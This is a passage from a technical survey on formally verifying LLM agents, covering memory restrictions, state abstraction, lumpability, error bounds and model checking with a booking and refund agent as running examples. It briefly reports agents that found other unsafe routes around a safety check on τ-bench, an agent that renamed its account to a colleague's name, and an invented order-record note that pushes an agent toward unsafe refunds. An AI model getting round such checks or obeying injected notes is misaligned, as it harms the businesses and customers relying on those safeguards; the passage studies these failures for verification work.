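A verifier can tighten the bound by hiding the state for the first n steps and then revealing it. This gives the exact answer if every run ends within n steps. But an agent that can delay, for example by repeatedly asking the customer an uninformative question, can wait until the state is revealed and then pay the thief, so the bound stays at 1 for every n.

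No algorithm can produce upper bounds that always converge to the true worst case. Searching through longer and longer plans gives lower bounds that converge to it, so a verifier that also had such upper bounds could eventually distinguish a worst case of at least 0.99 from one of at most 0.01, which no algorithm can always do.

A developer can sometimes get a better bound by changing the environment. Suppose the thief added the other card after the order was placed. If the surrounding program refunded only the card used for the order, the agent could no longer pay the thief. The bound would fall from 1 to 0, and the verifier could compute it without any information about the language model.

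## Limiting the agent's memory so that a finite model exists

A developer can also restrict what the agent remembers. If the agent carries only a few fields from one step to the next, instead of a whole conversation, a model checker may be able to list all of its memory states.

### Three kinds of memory

*Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025; revised January 2026) classifies agents by the memory that the surrounding program lets them keep between steps. Each run of an agent produces a trace, the sequence of its inputs and actions.

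| Memory between steps | Set of possible traces | Model for a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Limited to a fixed size | Regular: a machine with finitely many states can recognise them | A finite Markov chain or MDP |
| A stack of any height | Context-free: a machine with a stack can recognise them | A probabilistic pushdown system |
| Unlimited storage that the agent can read and write anywhere | Recursively enumerable: a program can list them, but may never be able to rule a trace out | No finite model in general |

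As before, the reachability equations work for a fixed-size memory, while the halting problem rules out a general algorithm for unlimited storage.

A stack is a store in which the agent can add or remove items only at the top. A pushdown system has infinitely many states because its stack can grow without limit, but a few equations may still describe it. Suppose each subtask finishes with probability 0.4 and otherwise starts two more subtasks, both of which must finish before it can. The probability x that a subtask ever finishes satisfies x = 0.4 + 0.6x². The solutions are 2/3 and 1, and the smaller one is correct, so a third of these subtasks never finish.

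The same software framework can produce agents with different kinds of memory. According to Koohestani and colleagues, LangGraph, a library for building agents as graphs, can produce agents with a fixed-size memory or a stack, depending on the settings. An agent that alternates between reasoning and tool calls has a fixed-size memory if it can reread only a fixed window of its history, but an unlimited one if it can keep adding notes forever and reread any of them. Several agents with fixed-size memories still form a finite system, unless they share a store that can grow without limit.

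### A booking agent in three designs

Koohestani and colleagues illustrate the classification with the example of a user asking an agent to book a flight to London for under $500. All three designs have the same tools, including ones that search for flights, check the user's calendar and book the flight.

The design with a fixed-size memory moves through five stages: get the destination, get the date, get the budget, confirm, and book. It stores each answer in a slot, a field with a finite list of allowed values. A model checker can then compute, for example, the probability that the agent books a flight without the user's confirmation. This probability may be high, because making the model finite does not make the agent safe.

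The stack design keeps a stack of unfinished tasks, with "plan trip" at the bottom. If the user wants the calendar checked first, the agent puts that task on top, completes it and returns to planning. The finished task is removed from the stack, so the agent must keep anything it learned from the calendar in its finite state or in the task below. Tasks can nest to any depth, but booking a flight doesn't need unlimited nesting. With four kinds of task and at most five on the stack, there are 1,365 possible stacks, so the model is finite again.

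An agent with unlimited storage can save files and notes, reread them, and continue searching indefinitely. This suits open-ended research, but verifying the agent then requires a step limit, a storage quota or an abstraction. Koohestani and colleagues recommend the most restricted design that can do the task, which for a typical booking means slots or a stack.

### The prompt has to come from the declared state

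The finite model depends on the assumption that nothing outside the declared state influences the language model. A program could track the five booking stages perfectly and still send the whole conversation to the model at every call. The agent's behaviour would then depend on the conversation, and the five stages would do little to determine it. Koohestani and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe the prompt as an implicit memory.

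Their formal condition for an exact abstraction doesn't rule it out. It requires that whenever two detailed configurations share an abstract state, the same input allows the same actions and the same next abstract states in both. The condition restricts which actions and next abstract states are possible, but not how likely they are.

Suppose two customers have filled in the same slots and neither has confirmed. One has been patient, while the other has written "just get it done" three times. In both cases the agent can either ask for confirmation or book at once, so the condition holds. But suppose the agent books at once with probability 0.01 for the patient customer and 0.30 for the impatient one (both numbers are invented). The finite model has one state for both customers, and no single booking probability is right for both.

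To prevent this, the program has to discard the old context after every step and build a new prompt from only the declared state and the latest input. If the model's weights, instructions and sampling settings stay fixed, equal states and inputs produce identical prompts and therefore identical action probabilities. Anything else the program puts into the prompt, such as the time or the number of failed attempts, becomes part of the state.

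The latest input also has to come from a finite list. Koohestani and colleagues assume that a converter maps each message or tool result to one of finitely many symbols, and they treat the converter as part of the environment. For a booking agent, the converter might have to turn "the weekend after my sister's wedding" into a date. If the converter is a language model, its mistakes may depend on the customer's wording, so the verifier has to estimate how often they happen.

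### Slots and free-text notes

Suppose the booking agent has slots for a destination (50 options), a date (30), a budget (10) and a yes-or-no confirmation, and moves through five stages. That makes 50 × 30 × 10 × 2 × 5 = 150,000 memory states. If the first three slots can also be empty, there are 173,910. A model checker can easily handle either number, and a verifier could build the prompt for every state and query the language model on it.

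Combining the agent's 150,000 memory states with 100 environment states would give at most 15 million joint states, which is within PRISM's usual range. Two such agents working side by side would be much harder to check, because their memories alone have 22.5 billion combinations.

Suppose the agent instead keeps the same information in a free-text note of 4,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the note has about 10^21,204 possible contents. Most bookings need only a line such as "London, 14 May, 500 dollars, confirmed", but the note could also contain "customer is in a hurry, skip the confirmation". Even a two-token note would have too many possible contents for a model checker to list.

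### Agents that overwrite their own notes

Long prompts are slow and expensive, so several research groups have trained language models to work with short ones. In *MEM1*, Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite a free-text note at every turn. The new note combines the old one with the latest search result, and the program deletes the earlier turns. The researchers trained the agent on tasks that combined two questions and tested it on tasks with up to 16. The table compares this agent with a standard model that has twice as many parameters and kept its full history.

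| Questions per task | Correct answers, MEM1 | Correct answers, larger model | Peak tokens, MEM1 | Peak tokens, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 640 | 1,560 |
| 8 | 1.87 | 1.55 | 801 | 4,470 |
| 16 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 1,040 | 3,840 |

MEM1 took 8.7 seconds per 16-question task, and the larger model took 29.7. But MEM1 answered only about two of the 16 questions correctly, hardly more than it got right when given eight. A limit of 20 turns per task may be part of the reason.

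Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, apply a similar idea to models that solve problems without tools. The model reasons in chunks of up to 8,000 tokens. After each chunk, the program keeps the question and the last 4,000 tokens, plus the first hundred tokens of reasoning in case they contain a plan. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to reason for up to 24,000 tokens in this way, matched or beat one that kept all its reasoning in the context. For reasoning that averages 96,000 tokens, they estimate that training would take 7 months instead of 27 on one H100 GPU.

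Other designs differ in what the program keeps. In *MemAgent* (2025), the model reads long texts in 5,000-token chunks and overwrites a 1,024-token memory as it goes. Its performance held up across memory lengths from 256 to 4,096 tokens. *IterResearch* (2025) builds each prompt from the question, an evolving report, and the latest action and result, and treats these together as the state of an MDP. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) uses a fixed-capacity numerical summary instead of text. Its agent needs about 250 kilobytes of memory in total, about 1% of what a full history would take after 4,000 steps.

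These designs nearly satisfy the rule that the prompt must depend only on the declared state, because old messages can affect later actions only through what the program keeps. MEM1's prompt also shows how many turns remain, so that number belongs in the state. A shorter memory makes an agent faster, but verification depends on how many different contents the memory can have. The next table assumes a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens.

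| Agent | What survives a step or chunk | Possible contents |
|---|---|---|
| Booking agent with slots | Four slots and a stage | 150,000 |
| *MemAgent*, shortest memory | 256 tokens | 10^1,357 |
| *MemAgent*, default memory | 1,024 tokens | 10^5,428 |
| Aghajohari and colleagues | Last 4,000 tokens | 10^21,204 |
| *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* | 250 kilobytes of numbers | About 10^600,000 |

A short prompt is not evidence that an agent has a small memory, because some newer agents keep much more information in files. *InfiAgent* (2026) rebuilds its prompt at every step from a workspace and the most recent actions, typically ten, and the workspace can grow without limit. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (2026), the program clears the context when it is nearly full, and the agent continues from a file of limited length that it has just written. The rest of the workspace also survives,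 so the agent can reread anything it saved there.

*MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) comes closer to the slot design. Its agent runs engineering simulations, and a finite-state machine controls the agent's progress. While building a simulation, the agent is always generating a step, verifying it, refining it, asking the engineer or recovering from a failure. When the agent moves between these states, the program can rebuild the prompt from files with a fixed structure. The agent passed 16 of 18 test runs, and its context stayed within bounds in all of them.

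The five states don't determine what the agent does, though they would be easy to check. Between prompt rebuilds, the agent accumulates context as other agents do, and it can open more files at any time. Lei and colleagues say that the agent's later work depends on both the rebuilt prompt and whatever it retrieves. A verifier would have to include the files in the state or prevent the agent from reading them.

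### Checking the workflow graph

Many developers already write down part of an agent's behaviour as a graph. Its nodes are steps such as a call to the language model, a tool call or a human review, and its edges show which step may follow which. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) automatically extracts such graphs from agents built with four common frameworks and checks them before deployment.

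Their tool makes six structural checks:

- The agent can reach every exit from the start.
- It can reach some exit from every step it can get to.
- No step other than an exit is a dead end.
- Every edge leaving a routing step has a condition.
- The graph contains a human review.
- Every tool step names its tools.

An optional version of the human-review check tests whether every path to a sensitive tool passes through a review. This makes it more useful for safety than the standard version, which would accept a graph whose only review is on a path that never leads to a refund.

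A developer can also write rules about the order of events. The tool turns each rule into a small automaton that tracks whether a run has broken it, then searches all combinations of graph node and automaton state. A graph with 12 nodes and a rule with two automaton states give at most 24 combinations. On artificial graphs with 5,000 nodes, the structural checks took about 105 milliseconds. The 18 workflows in the main test had only 5 to 12 nodes each. The tool found structural defects in five of them, but this doesn't show how common such defects are in practice, because Xavier and colleagues wrote the workflows themselves and deliberately included typical defects.

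The graph leaves out probabilities, the text that the language model writes, the conditions that decide which edge the agent follows, and any changes to the graph during a run. For the refund agent, the path check could prove that every refund follows a human review, whatever the language model writes. It couldn't prove that the agent stops when the reviewer rejects the refund, because that depends on the condition attached to an edge. And if the language model may call any tool at any time, the graph rules out very little.

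The search considers every path in the graph, so it may raise false alarms about paths that no real run would take. It shouldn't miss a violation of the rule as written if the extracted graph is correct, but the rule may be weaker than it looks. For example, one test rule requires an approval after every software deployment. Its automaton reports a violation only if a second deployment happens before an approval, so a run with one deployment and no approval passes.

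Extraction can also introduce errors. For LangGraph, the tool counts a step as a human review if its name contains "human". It therefore misses reviews with other names and would count an automatic step called "humanize_reply" as a review.

### What the agent can no longer do

An agent with only the booking slots has nowhere to record that a passenger needs a wheelchair. The developer can add a slot for it, but each yes-or-no slot doubles the number of states. Vardhan points out in *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents* that an agent with finite internal memory can only compute functions that need finite memory. For example, it can't recognise every order number it has ever seen if there is no limit on how many there are. A database could do this for the agent, but then the database has to be part of the environment's state.

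Limiting an agent's memory can greatly reduce its accuracy. In *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026) trained the same model with different kinds of memory and had it read up to 968,000 tokens of records before it saw the questions. Agents that summarised or deleted old text answered at most 21% of the questions correctly. An agent that summarised but could also search a complete log of its history answered 95–97% correctly. On research tasks where the agents knew the questions from the start, the searchable log improved accuracy over summaries by only 8.8 percentage points. Limiting memory reduces accuracy most when an agent can't predict what it will need. But a log of 968,000 tokens has about 10^5,131,397 possible contents, so an agent with such a log is also far harder to verify.

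Aghajohari and colleagues also found that deleting reasoning made little difference to larger models' performance on small crosswords but lowered it on 14-by-14 grids, where the solved words may not fit into the remaining text. Performance may drop more in models that are not trained to keep notes. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o the shortened prompts in an online shopping test, its average score fell from 25.5 to 13.8.

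Restricting the agent's actions instead of its memory can also have drawbacks. Dantas and colleagues describe a study on τ-bench in which a safety check blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

A compromise is to restrict only the part of the system that controls dangerous actions. Koohestani and colleagues suggest, as future work, using a finite controller to decide which tool calls go through, while the components behind it are less restricted. In the refund example, the language model could keep its whole conversation and request refunds freely. A small program would issue a refund only if the payment record shows no earlier one and the customer's first answer to the security question was right. The program would only have to store whether that answer was right,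 wrong or not yet given.

Since the program always blocks second refunds, an unsafe refund now requires an impostor who answers correctly and an order that nobody has refunded. The probability is at most 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.0095, whatever the language model does, compared with 0.0975 if the program only limits each ticket to one refund. The verifier needs at most 24 × 3 = 72 joint states to compute this bound, and none of them contains text. However, one in ten genuine customers gets the first answer wrong, and a human would have to handle their refunds.

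## Merging histories into a small set of states

Cutting down an agent's memory changes the agent, which a verifier auditing somebody else's product usually can't do. The verifier can instead simplify only the model of the agent. To do this, the verifier sorts all possible histories into a few groups, treats each group as one abstract state, and estimates how often runs move from group to group. The resulting Markov chain can be as small as the verifier likes, but its results may be wrong if histories in the same group lead to different outcomes.

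### Eight states for the refund agent

Predicate abstraction is a simple way to form the groups. The verifier chooses yes-or-no questions about a state, called predicates, and keeps only the answers. *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (2016) applies this to logged runs. With the single predicate "this variable is above 1", two four-step logs become 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1.

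For the refund agent, three natural predicates are whether the agent has checked the customer's identity (by asking the security question), looked up the order, and issued a refund. They give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 abstract states, each written as three digits in that order, with 1 for true and 0 for false. If the agent looks up the order and then issues a refund without checking the customer's identity, the run goes from 000 to 010 to 011. Once a predicate becomes true, it stays true, so a run changes its abstract state at most three times, however long the conversation.

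The log is enough to answer these three questions, but it doesn't show whether a refund was unsafe. To check that, the verifier has to group joint states, which include the hidden facts, and add the violation marker as a fourth predicate. The marker can be on only after a refund, so there are now 12 abstract states. In a test environment, the verifier sets the hidden facts, so it can record the marker.

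These predicates leave out everything the customer wrote, everything the lookups returned, and whether the customer answered the security question correctly. If the agent has checked nothing else, a refund is unsafe with probability 0.06 after a correct answer and 0.33 after a wrong one. Both cases count as "identity checked", but no single probability fits both.

### When merging loses nothing

Let P(G | s) be the probability that the next state after s belongs to group G. Merging is exact if, whenever two states s and t are in the same group, P(G | s) = P(G | t) for every group G. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) credits this condition, called lumpability, to Kemeny and Snell (1960). If the condition holds and no group mixes safe and unsafe states, the merged chain has the same reachability probabilities as the full one.

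Two histories can share an abstract state if the total probabilities match across outputs that have the same effect on what happens later. Suppose that after one history the agent issues a refund and writes "Refund issued" with probability 0.3, or issues it and writes "Your money is on its way" with probability 0.4. After another history, it issues a refund with probability 0.7 and always uses the same words. The total probability of a refund is 0.7 in both cases, so the histories can share an abstract state if the wording makes no difference to what happens later.

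In an MDP, the condition has to hold for each action separately. Verification researchers call a grouping of this kind a probabilistic bisimulation. Li, Walsh and Littman compared several ways of grouping the states of an MDP in 2006, and Chittepu and colleagues summarise three of them:

- Model-irrelevance: merged states have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each group.
- Q-irrelevance: each action has the same value in all merged states.
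- π-irrelevance: a given policy picks the same action in all merged states.

Each condition is weaker than the one above it, so it allows larger groups. π-irrelevance is too weak for a verifier. For example, the refund agent might issue a refund on both of two tickets, even though one order has already been refunded and the other hasn't.

*The Critical Horizon* applies lumpability to language-model reasoning by grouping all token sequences with the same content into one abstract state. It calls lumpability a modelling choice because a modeller can define the groups so that the condition holds. This is always possible, since the condition holds if every history has its own group. But the agent's behaviour determines how large the groups can be. If the agent reacts to a customer's tone, messages with the same content but different tones have to stay in separate groups.

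Marcus Hutter proved in 2014 that a planner can use groups of histories that don't form a Markov process if the best achievable value of each action is nearly the same for all histories in a group. Solving an MDP built on these groups still gives a nearly optimal policy for the original problem.

A similar argument works for the risk of a fixed agent. Suppose all histories in a group G have the same probability X(G) of ever reaching an unsafe state. Averaging their reachability equations, with any weights, gives

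X(G) = Σ P̄(G′ | G) · X(G′), summed over all groups G′

where P̄ is the average transition probability. This is the merged chain's own equation, which has only one solution, so the merged chain gives the right risk even if it isn't lumpable.

For example, suppose one history leads to an unsafe refund at the next step with probability 0.1 and otherwise ends safely. Another leads with probability 0.2 to a second group, where half of the runs end in an unsafe refund. Both histories have a total risk of 0.1, so the merged chain also gives 0.1, whatever the mix. However, it would still give the wrong probability of an unsafe refund at the next step. Checking the condition also requires knowing the risks that the verifier is meant to compute.

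### Small errors over many steps

In practice, merged histories behave almost alike at best. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. If, after every history, the true distribution over the next group is within total variation distance e of the merged chain's distribution, then the merged chain's probability for any event over the first n steps is off by at most n × e.

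To see why, suppose the agent and the merged chain run side by side with shared random numbers. Their random choices can be matched so that they separate with probability at most e at each step. The chance that they separate within n steps is then at most n × e, and until they do, they agree on whether the run has become unsafe.

With e = 0.01 and 200 steps, the bound is 2, which is useless because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. A sharper version of the argument gives 1 − (1 − e)^n, or 0.87. No better bound is possible in general, because the error can be this large. For example, an agent with a 1% chance of issuing an unsafe refund at each step has an 87% chance of issuing at least one within 200 steps, but a model that sets the 1% to zero puts that chance at zero too.

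The n × e bound guarantees an error of at most one percentage point over 200 steps only if e is at most 0.00005. Even showing with 95% confidence that a single event is rarer than that takes about 60,000 independent observations of the same abstract state, and the event must not occur in any of them.

Chittepu and colleagues prove a related bound for agents that act on a summary of their history. Replacing the full history with the summary changes the success rate by at most the sum, over all steps, of the average distance between the action probabilities under the two inputs. Their agent's behaviour changes because it receives the summary as input, whereas a verifier's grouping of histories does not change the agent.

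They consider matching the full-history agent's behaviour unnecessarily strict, so they search for short programs that keep at least 90% of its success rate. On six kinds of household task in a text game, the programs shortened the agent's input by 7% to 71%, with no systematic change in success. The 7% reduction was on a task that involves finding two objects, where the best program still kept something close to the recent history. But a verifier can't rely on success rates alone, because an agent with shortened input might complete as many tickets as the original while issuing twice as many unsafe refunds.

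Subramanian and colleagues (2022) developed a general theory of such summaries, which they call approximate information states. The agent must be able to update the summary from its previous version and the latest action and observation. The summary must also predict the next reward and the next summary to within stated errors. The loss from planning with it then has an upper bound that adds up these errors over time. Majumdar likewise finds that errors in compressing the history add a loss proportional to their size, but leaves the constant of proportionality unspecified. Bounds like these can be enough for planning when losing a few percent of the reward is acceptable, but not for verifying whether a risk is above 1%.

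### One state, two kinds of ticket

Suppose that one in ten order records contains a note, such as "customer pre-approved for refunds", that raises the refund agent's probability of issuing an unsafe refund from 0.01 to 0.40 per step. (These numbers are invented too.) The note stays in the context once the agent has read it, so a ticket never changes from one kind to the other. The eight-state model puts tickets with and without the note in the same state, "order looked up".

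The average rate per step is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.049. Over ten steps, a merged model with this rate gives a risk of 1 − 0.951^10, or 39.5%. The true risk is 9.6% for ordinary tickets and 99.4% for those with the note, for an average of 18.5% across all tickets. The merged model's estimate is about twice the true average and is far from the risk for either kind of ticket.

The cause is the same as with the calm and threatening customers. The merged model in effect redraws the kind of ticket at every step. By the tenth step, nearly all tickets with the note have gone wrong, and the average rate among the remaining tickets has fallen from 0.049 to 0.0105.

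*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example of the same problem, in which grouping two states makes the next transition depend on earlier history. It adds that a grouping doesn't determine a unique abstract model, because the modeller must also choose how much weight to give each merged state. In the refund example, the 0.049 comes from the mix of tickets at the first step. A verifier who instead counted all steps in many ten-step logs would get about 0.021, because ordinary tickets last longer and so contribute more steps.

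| Steps | True average risk | Merged model, rate 0.049 | Merged model, rate 0.021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 8.2% | 9.6% | 4.1% |
| 5 | 13.6% | 22.2% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 18.5% | 39.5% | 19.1% |
| 20 | 26.4% | 63.4% | 34.5% |

The rate from the logs appears accurate over ten steps, the length of the logged runs, but it underestimates the risk over two steps by half and overestimates the risk over twenty.

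Merging can also make long runs look much too safe. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative chain in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability 0.03, and a contaminated run fails with probability 0.05. About 11% of runs survive 100 steps if contaminated runs never recover, compared with about 60% if they recover with probability 0.25 per step.

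Suppose a verifier merges the "clean" and "contaminated" states into one and estimates its failure rate from ten-step tests without recovery. Few runs have had time to go wrong by then, so the estimate is about 0.55% per step. The merged chain then predicts that 43% of runs will fail within 100 steps, but the true figure is 89%.

### Why text makes bad groupings likely

A language model can reread its whole context at every step, so a single sentence in a tool result may affect all its later actions. Predicates about which tools the agent has called don't record that sentence.

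Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was. The agent renamed its logged-in account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A predicate such as "question sent" would put this run in the same state as one where the question had reached the right person.

They also had Claude, Anthropic's language model, annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. A model with coarse labels may therefore not distinguish a failing run from a successful one for much of the run.

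Earlier mistakes can make later ones more likely. Wang and colleagues cite results for SWE-agent, a coding agent. With GPT-4, its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain part of this difference, but that wouldn't help the verifier, because a single "about to edit" state would still cover two very different success rates.

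Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, studied 7,003 runs in which 22 models attempted 108 tasks with realistic tools, usually three times each. For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs. After a call to a tool outside this list, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too, which more than doubled the usual rate. A verifier could add the predicate "the last call was outside the list", but Lee's result doesn't show whether that would be enough or whether earlier calls also matter.

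A model's earlier errors can affect its later performance even when the task doesn't depend on the past. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Gemma 3, an openly available model, on a task that requires no long memory. The model did significantly better when it was shown fewer of its earlier turns. Grouping histories by the task's current state would therefore have been inexact, even though that state was enough to do the task.

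Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, chains of arithmetic steps. The 24-step tasks were identical to the first halves of the 48-step tasks. Among runs with no mistakes in the first 18 steps, 1.8% went wrong in steps 19 to 24 of the short version, compared with 13.4% in the same steps of the long version. A POMDP whose state was "18 steps done, all correct" would have merged these two cases.

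In a further experiment, Zhao separated the possible causes. Lengthening the lists of numbers in the prompt lowered accuracy on the first 24 steps by 11.5 percentage points, even though the extra numbers were irrelevant to those steps. Asking for more steps with the same lists changed accuracy by only 1.3 points. The tasks involved no tools, but the results show that irrelevant text can change how often a model makes mistakes.

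### Intervals and worst cases

A verifier can keep a merged state but use an interval Markov chain, which gives each transition probability a range instead of a single value. Here the range is 0.01 to 0.40, and the probability can take any value in it at every step. Over ten steps, the risk is then between 9.6% and 99.4%. These bounds are sound because they include the true average and the risk for each kind of ticket, but they are too wide to help anyone decide whether to deploy the agent.

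The range also has to cover every history in the group, including those that never came up in testing. If some message could make the agent certain to issue an unsafe refund, the upper end of the range would have to be 1.

The verifier can also let an imaginary opponent make the uncertain choices instead of estimating a range, which turns the chain into an MDP. Koohestani and colleagues do this for tools whose behaviour the model doesn't specify. If the opponent also makes the language model's choices, the result is the worst case over all policies. For a refund agent limited to one refund per ticket, this is 0.0975.

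### Splitting states where it matters

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement starts with a coarse model and refines it only where necessary. The verifier can start with no predicates, as *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) explains. If the model checker finds a path to an unsafe state, the verifier checks whether the real system could follow it. If not, the path is spurious, and the verifier removes it from the model by adding predicates that split the abstract states along it. This continues until the property holds or the verifier finds a real violation.

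The small program from the earlier example checks the payment record and the first security answer before issuing a refund. If the abstract model records that the customer has answered, but not whether the answer was right, then in the worst case it allows a refund after any answer, and the bound on the risk is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. In the path that creates this risk, an impostor answers and receives a refund.

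The real program blocks that path whenever the answer is wrong. Splitting "answered" into "answered rightly" and "answered wrongly" therefore lowers the bound to 0.0475 × 0.2 = 0.0095, the exact worst case, but it adds a few states.

This works well here because the rule is a line of code. Craig interpolation, the technique in the paper's title, derives new predicates from a logical proof that a path is impossible. When a language model makes the choice, a verifier usually has no such proof and can only run the agent again. A one-in-a-thousand path has a 37% chance of never appearing in a thousand runs, so its absence doesn't show that it is spurious.

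Koohestani and colleagues note that when a model includes probabilities, a counterexample may have to be a whole set of runs, because no single run accounts for the excessive risk. It may not be obvious which abstract state to split. Repeated splitting also makes the model grow quickly. Adding 20 predicates could turn the refund model's 12 states into about 12.6 million.

For the tickets with the note, one predicate would be enough, namely whether the context contains the note. The model would then have two states with constant rates and give the correct average of 18.5%. But the verifier has to know about the note first, and has to recognise paraphrases of it.

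### Tests that reveal a bad grouping

If a grouping is lumpable, knowing the previous abstract state as well as the present one does not help predict the next. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) tests for this by fitting a Markov chain to an agent's logs and comparing it with a second-order model, whose probabilities depend on the last two abstract states. The comparison uses the Akaike information criterion, which favours a close fit to the data and penalises each free parameter.

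The penalty can be large. With eight abstract states and two possible endings, the simple chain has 72 free probabilities and the second-order model has 576. With only a few runs, the simple chain may score better merely because there is too little data to show that it's wrong.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* also compares how long successful runs take in the logs and in the fitted chain. In 15 sets of artificial logs that depended on the last two states, the fitted chains were all wrong, but this timing test rejected none of them. The order test rejected all of them. In 30 sets generated by a true Markov chain, the two tests together accepted every fitted chain.

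The order test can miss the effects of earlier events because it adds only one earlier step. A note that the agent read thirty steps ago may not show up in the last two abstract states. Checking predictions over longer stretches can help. The verifier fits the chain to some of the runs and predicts what share of the others will have become unsafe after two, five, ten and twenty steps. In the example with the note, the rate of 0.021 passes at ten steps but fails clearly at two and at twenty.

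*Measuring the Unmeasurable* makes this kind of comparison for logs in the style of seven agent frameworks. Chains fitted to half the logs predicted the share of successes by each step in the other half to within 5.3 percentage points. But the logs came from a controlled simulation, and the paper leaves raw runs from τ-bench and SWE-bench, a software-engineering test, to future work.

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) tests state abstractions of transformers on hidden Markov models, where the true states are known. It scores the abstractions on new data by both their accuracy and the probability they gave to what actually happened. Accuracy alone would be misleading for rare violations. Whether the chance of an unsafe refund is 0.01 or 0.40, the most likely next step is safe, so a model that always predicts safety is as accurate as one that distinguishes the two cases.

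Running the same task several times can show what kind of mistake the grouping makes. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed a simple model in which an agent fails at a constant rate per minute of the time a human would need for the task. In 2026, Ord concluded that the rate probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows that the published success curves can't establish this, because a mixture of tasks with different constant rates produces the same curves.

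The refund example shows how repeated runs can help. In a single run, 86.4% of tickets get through five steps safely and 81.5% get through ten. If every step of every ticket had the same failure rate, the second figure would be 0.864², or 74.6%, so the one-state model is wrong. Now suppose the verifier runs every ticket twice, with the note present in both runs or in neither. Both runs get through five steps safely for 81.5% of tickets. This matches the share that gets through ten steps in one run, as expected if each ticket has its own constant rate. The verifier then knows to look for a difference between tickets.

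Zhao applied this comparison to Qwen3-8B on the 48-step arithmetic tasks. The share of runs still correct at step 48 was 49.5 percentage points lower than the share of pairs in which both runs were correct at step 24. The error rate therefore rose during at least some tasks, and a model fitted to the first 24 steps would have predicted far too few errors in the last 24.

A verifier can find out which part of the history matters by comparing runs within one abstract state. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) contains a suitable method, which it uses to study when agents end a 20-step episode by making a claim. It models the log-odds of this event at each step as a baseline for that step plus a contribution from each experimental factor. For a merged state, the factors would be features of the history, such as the number of earlier errors or the presence of an instruction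 in a tool result. If the grouping is exact, none of these features should change the odds. In the refund example, the note would multiply the odds of an unsafe refund by 66.

An algorithm can also find which histories to keep separate. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to label each action and result, then arranges the labelled runs in a tree. The Alergia algorithm merges branches that have similar continuations, so two histories that end in the same label can remain separate states if they tend to continue differently. ProbGuard, a monitoring system, also learns a Markov chain from agent runs, but it fixes the states in advance.

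Learning the states this way takes a lot of data, because Alergia merges branches unless it finds a statistically clear difference between them. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used 20 runs for each of 12 test machines. Judging from the learned chain in one example, every path they observed ends in success. But even 20 successes in 20 runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 14%.

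## Building the finite model and reading its guarantee

After choosing the states, a verifier has to get the transition probabilities. If each state determines the whole prompt, the verifier can query the language model in every state. For a single short reply, the verifier can read the probabilities off the model token by token. For agents with long contexts, the verifier usually has to estimate them from a log of past runs. A verifier who needs only one number can skip the states and count how many runs go wrong. Researchers have tried all of these methods, mostly on small examples, and each guarantee leaves out something different.

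### Querying the model in every reachable state

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, built a tool for agents whose language model sees only the current state. The user supplies the environment as an MDP, a template that turns a state into a prompt, and a parser that turns the model's reply into an action. The tool then does the following:

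1. It writes the prompt for the starting state and queries the language model.
2. It parses the reply into an action.
3. It looks up in the MDP which states this action can lead to, and with what probabilities.
4. It repeats these steps for every new state until it finds no more.
5. It passes the resulting Markov chain to Storm, which computes the reachability probability.

The tool never queries states that the agent can't reach, which saves a lot of work. It also fixes the random seed, so the same prompt always gets the same reply.

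Gross and colleagues tested five small, openly available language models and compared them with neural networks trained on each task by trial and error. In the game Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid of ice to reach a frisbee in the opposite corner. Four of the squares are holes. A move goes in the intended direction a third of the time, and otherwise the agent slips to one side. In a simple stock market, the agent buys, holds or sells, and goes bankrupt if it has neither money nor stocks.

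| Agent | Chance of falling into the water | States | Chance of bankruptcy | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0.98 | 17 | No result after five hours | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 17 | 0.15 | 691 |
| Gemma 3n | 0.96 | 17 | 0 | 48 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.96 | 17 | 0 | 94 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 4 | 0 | 48 |
| Trained baseline | 0.18 | 14 | 0 | 130 |

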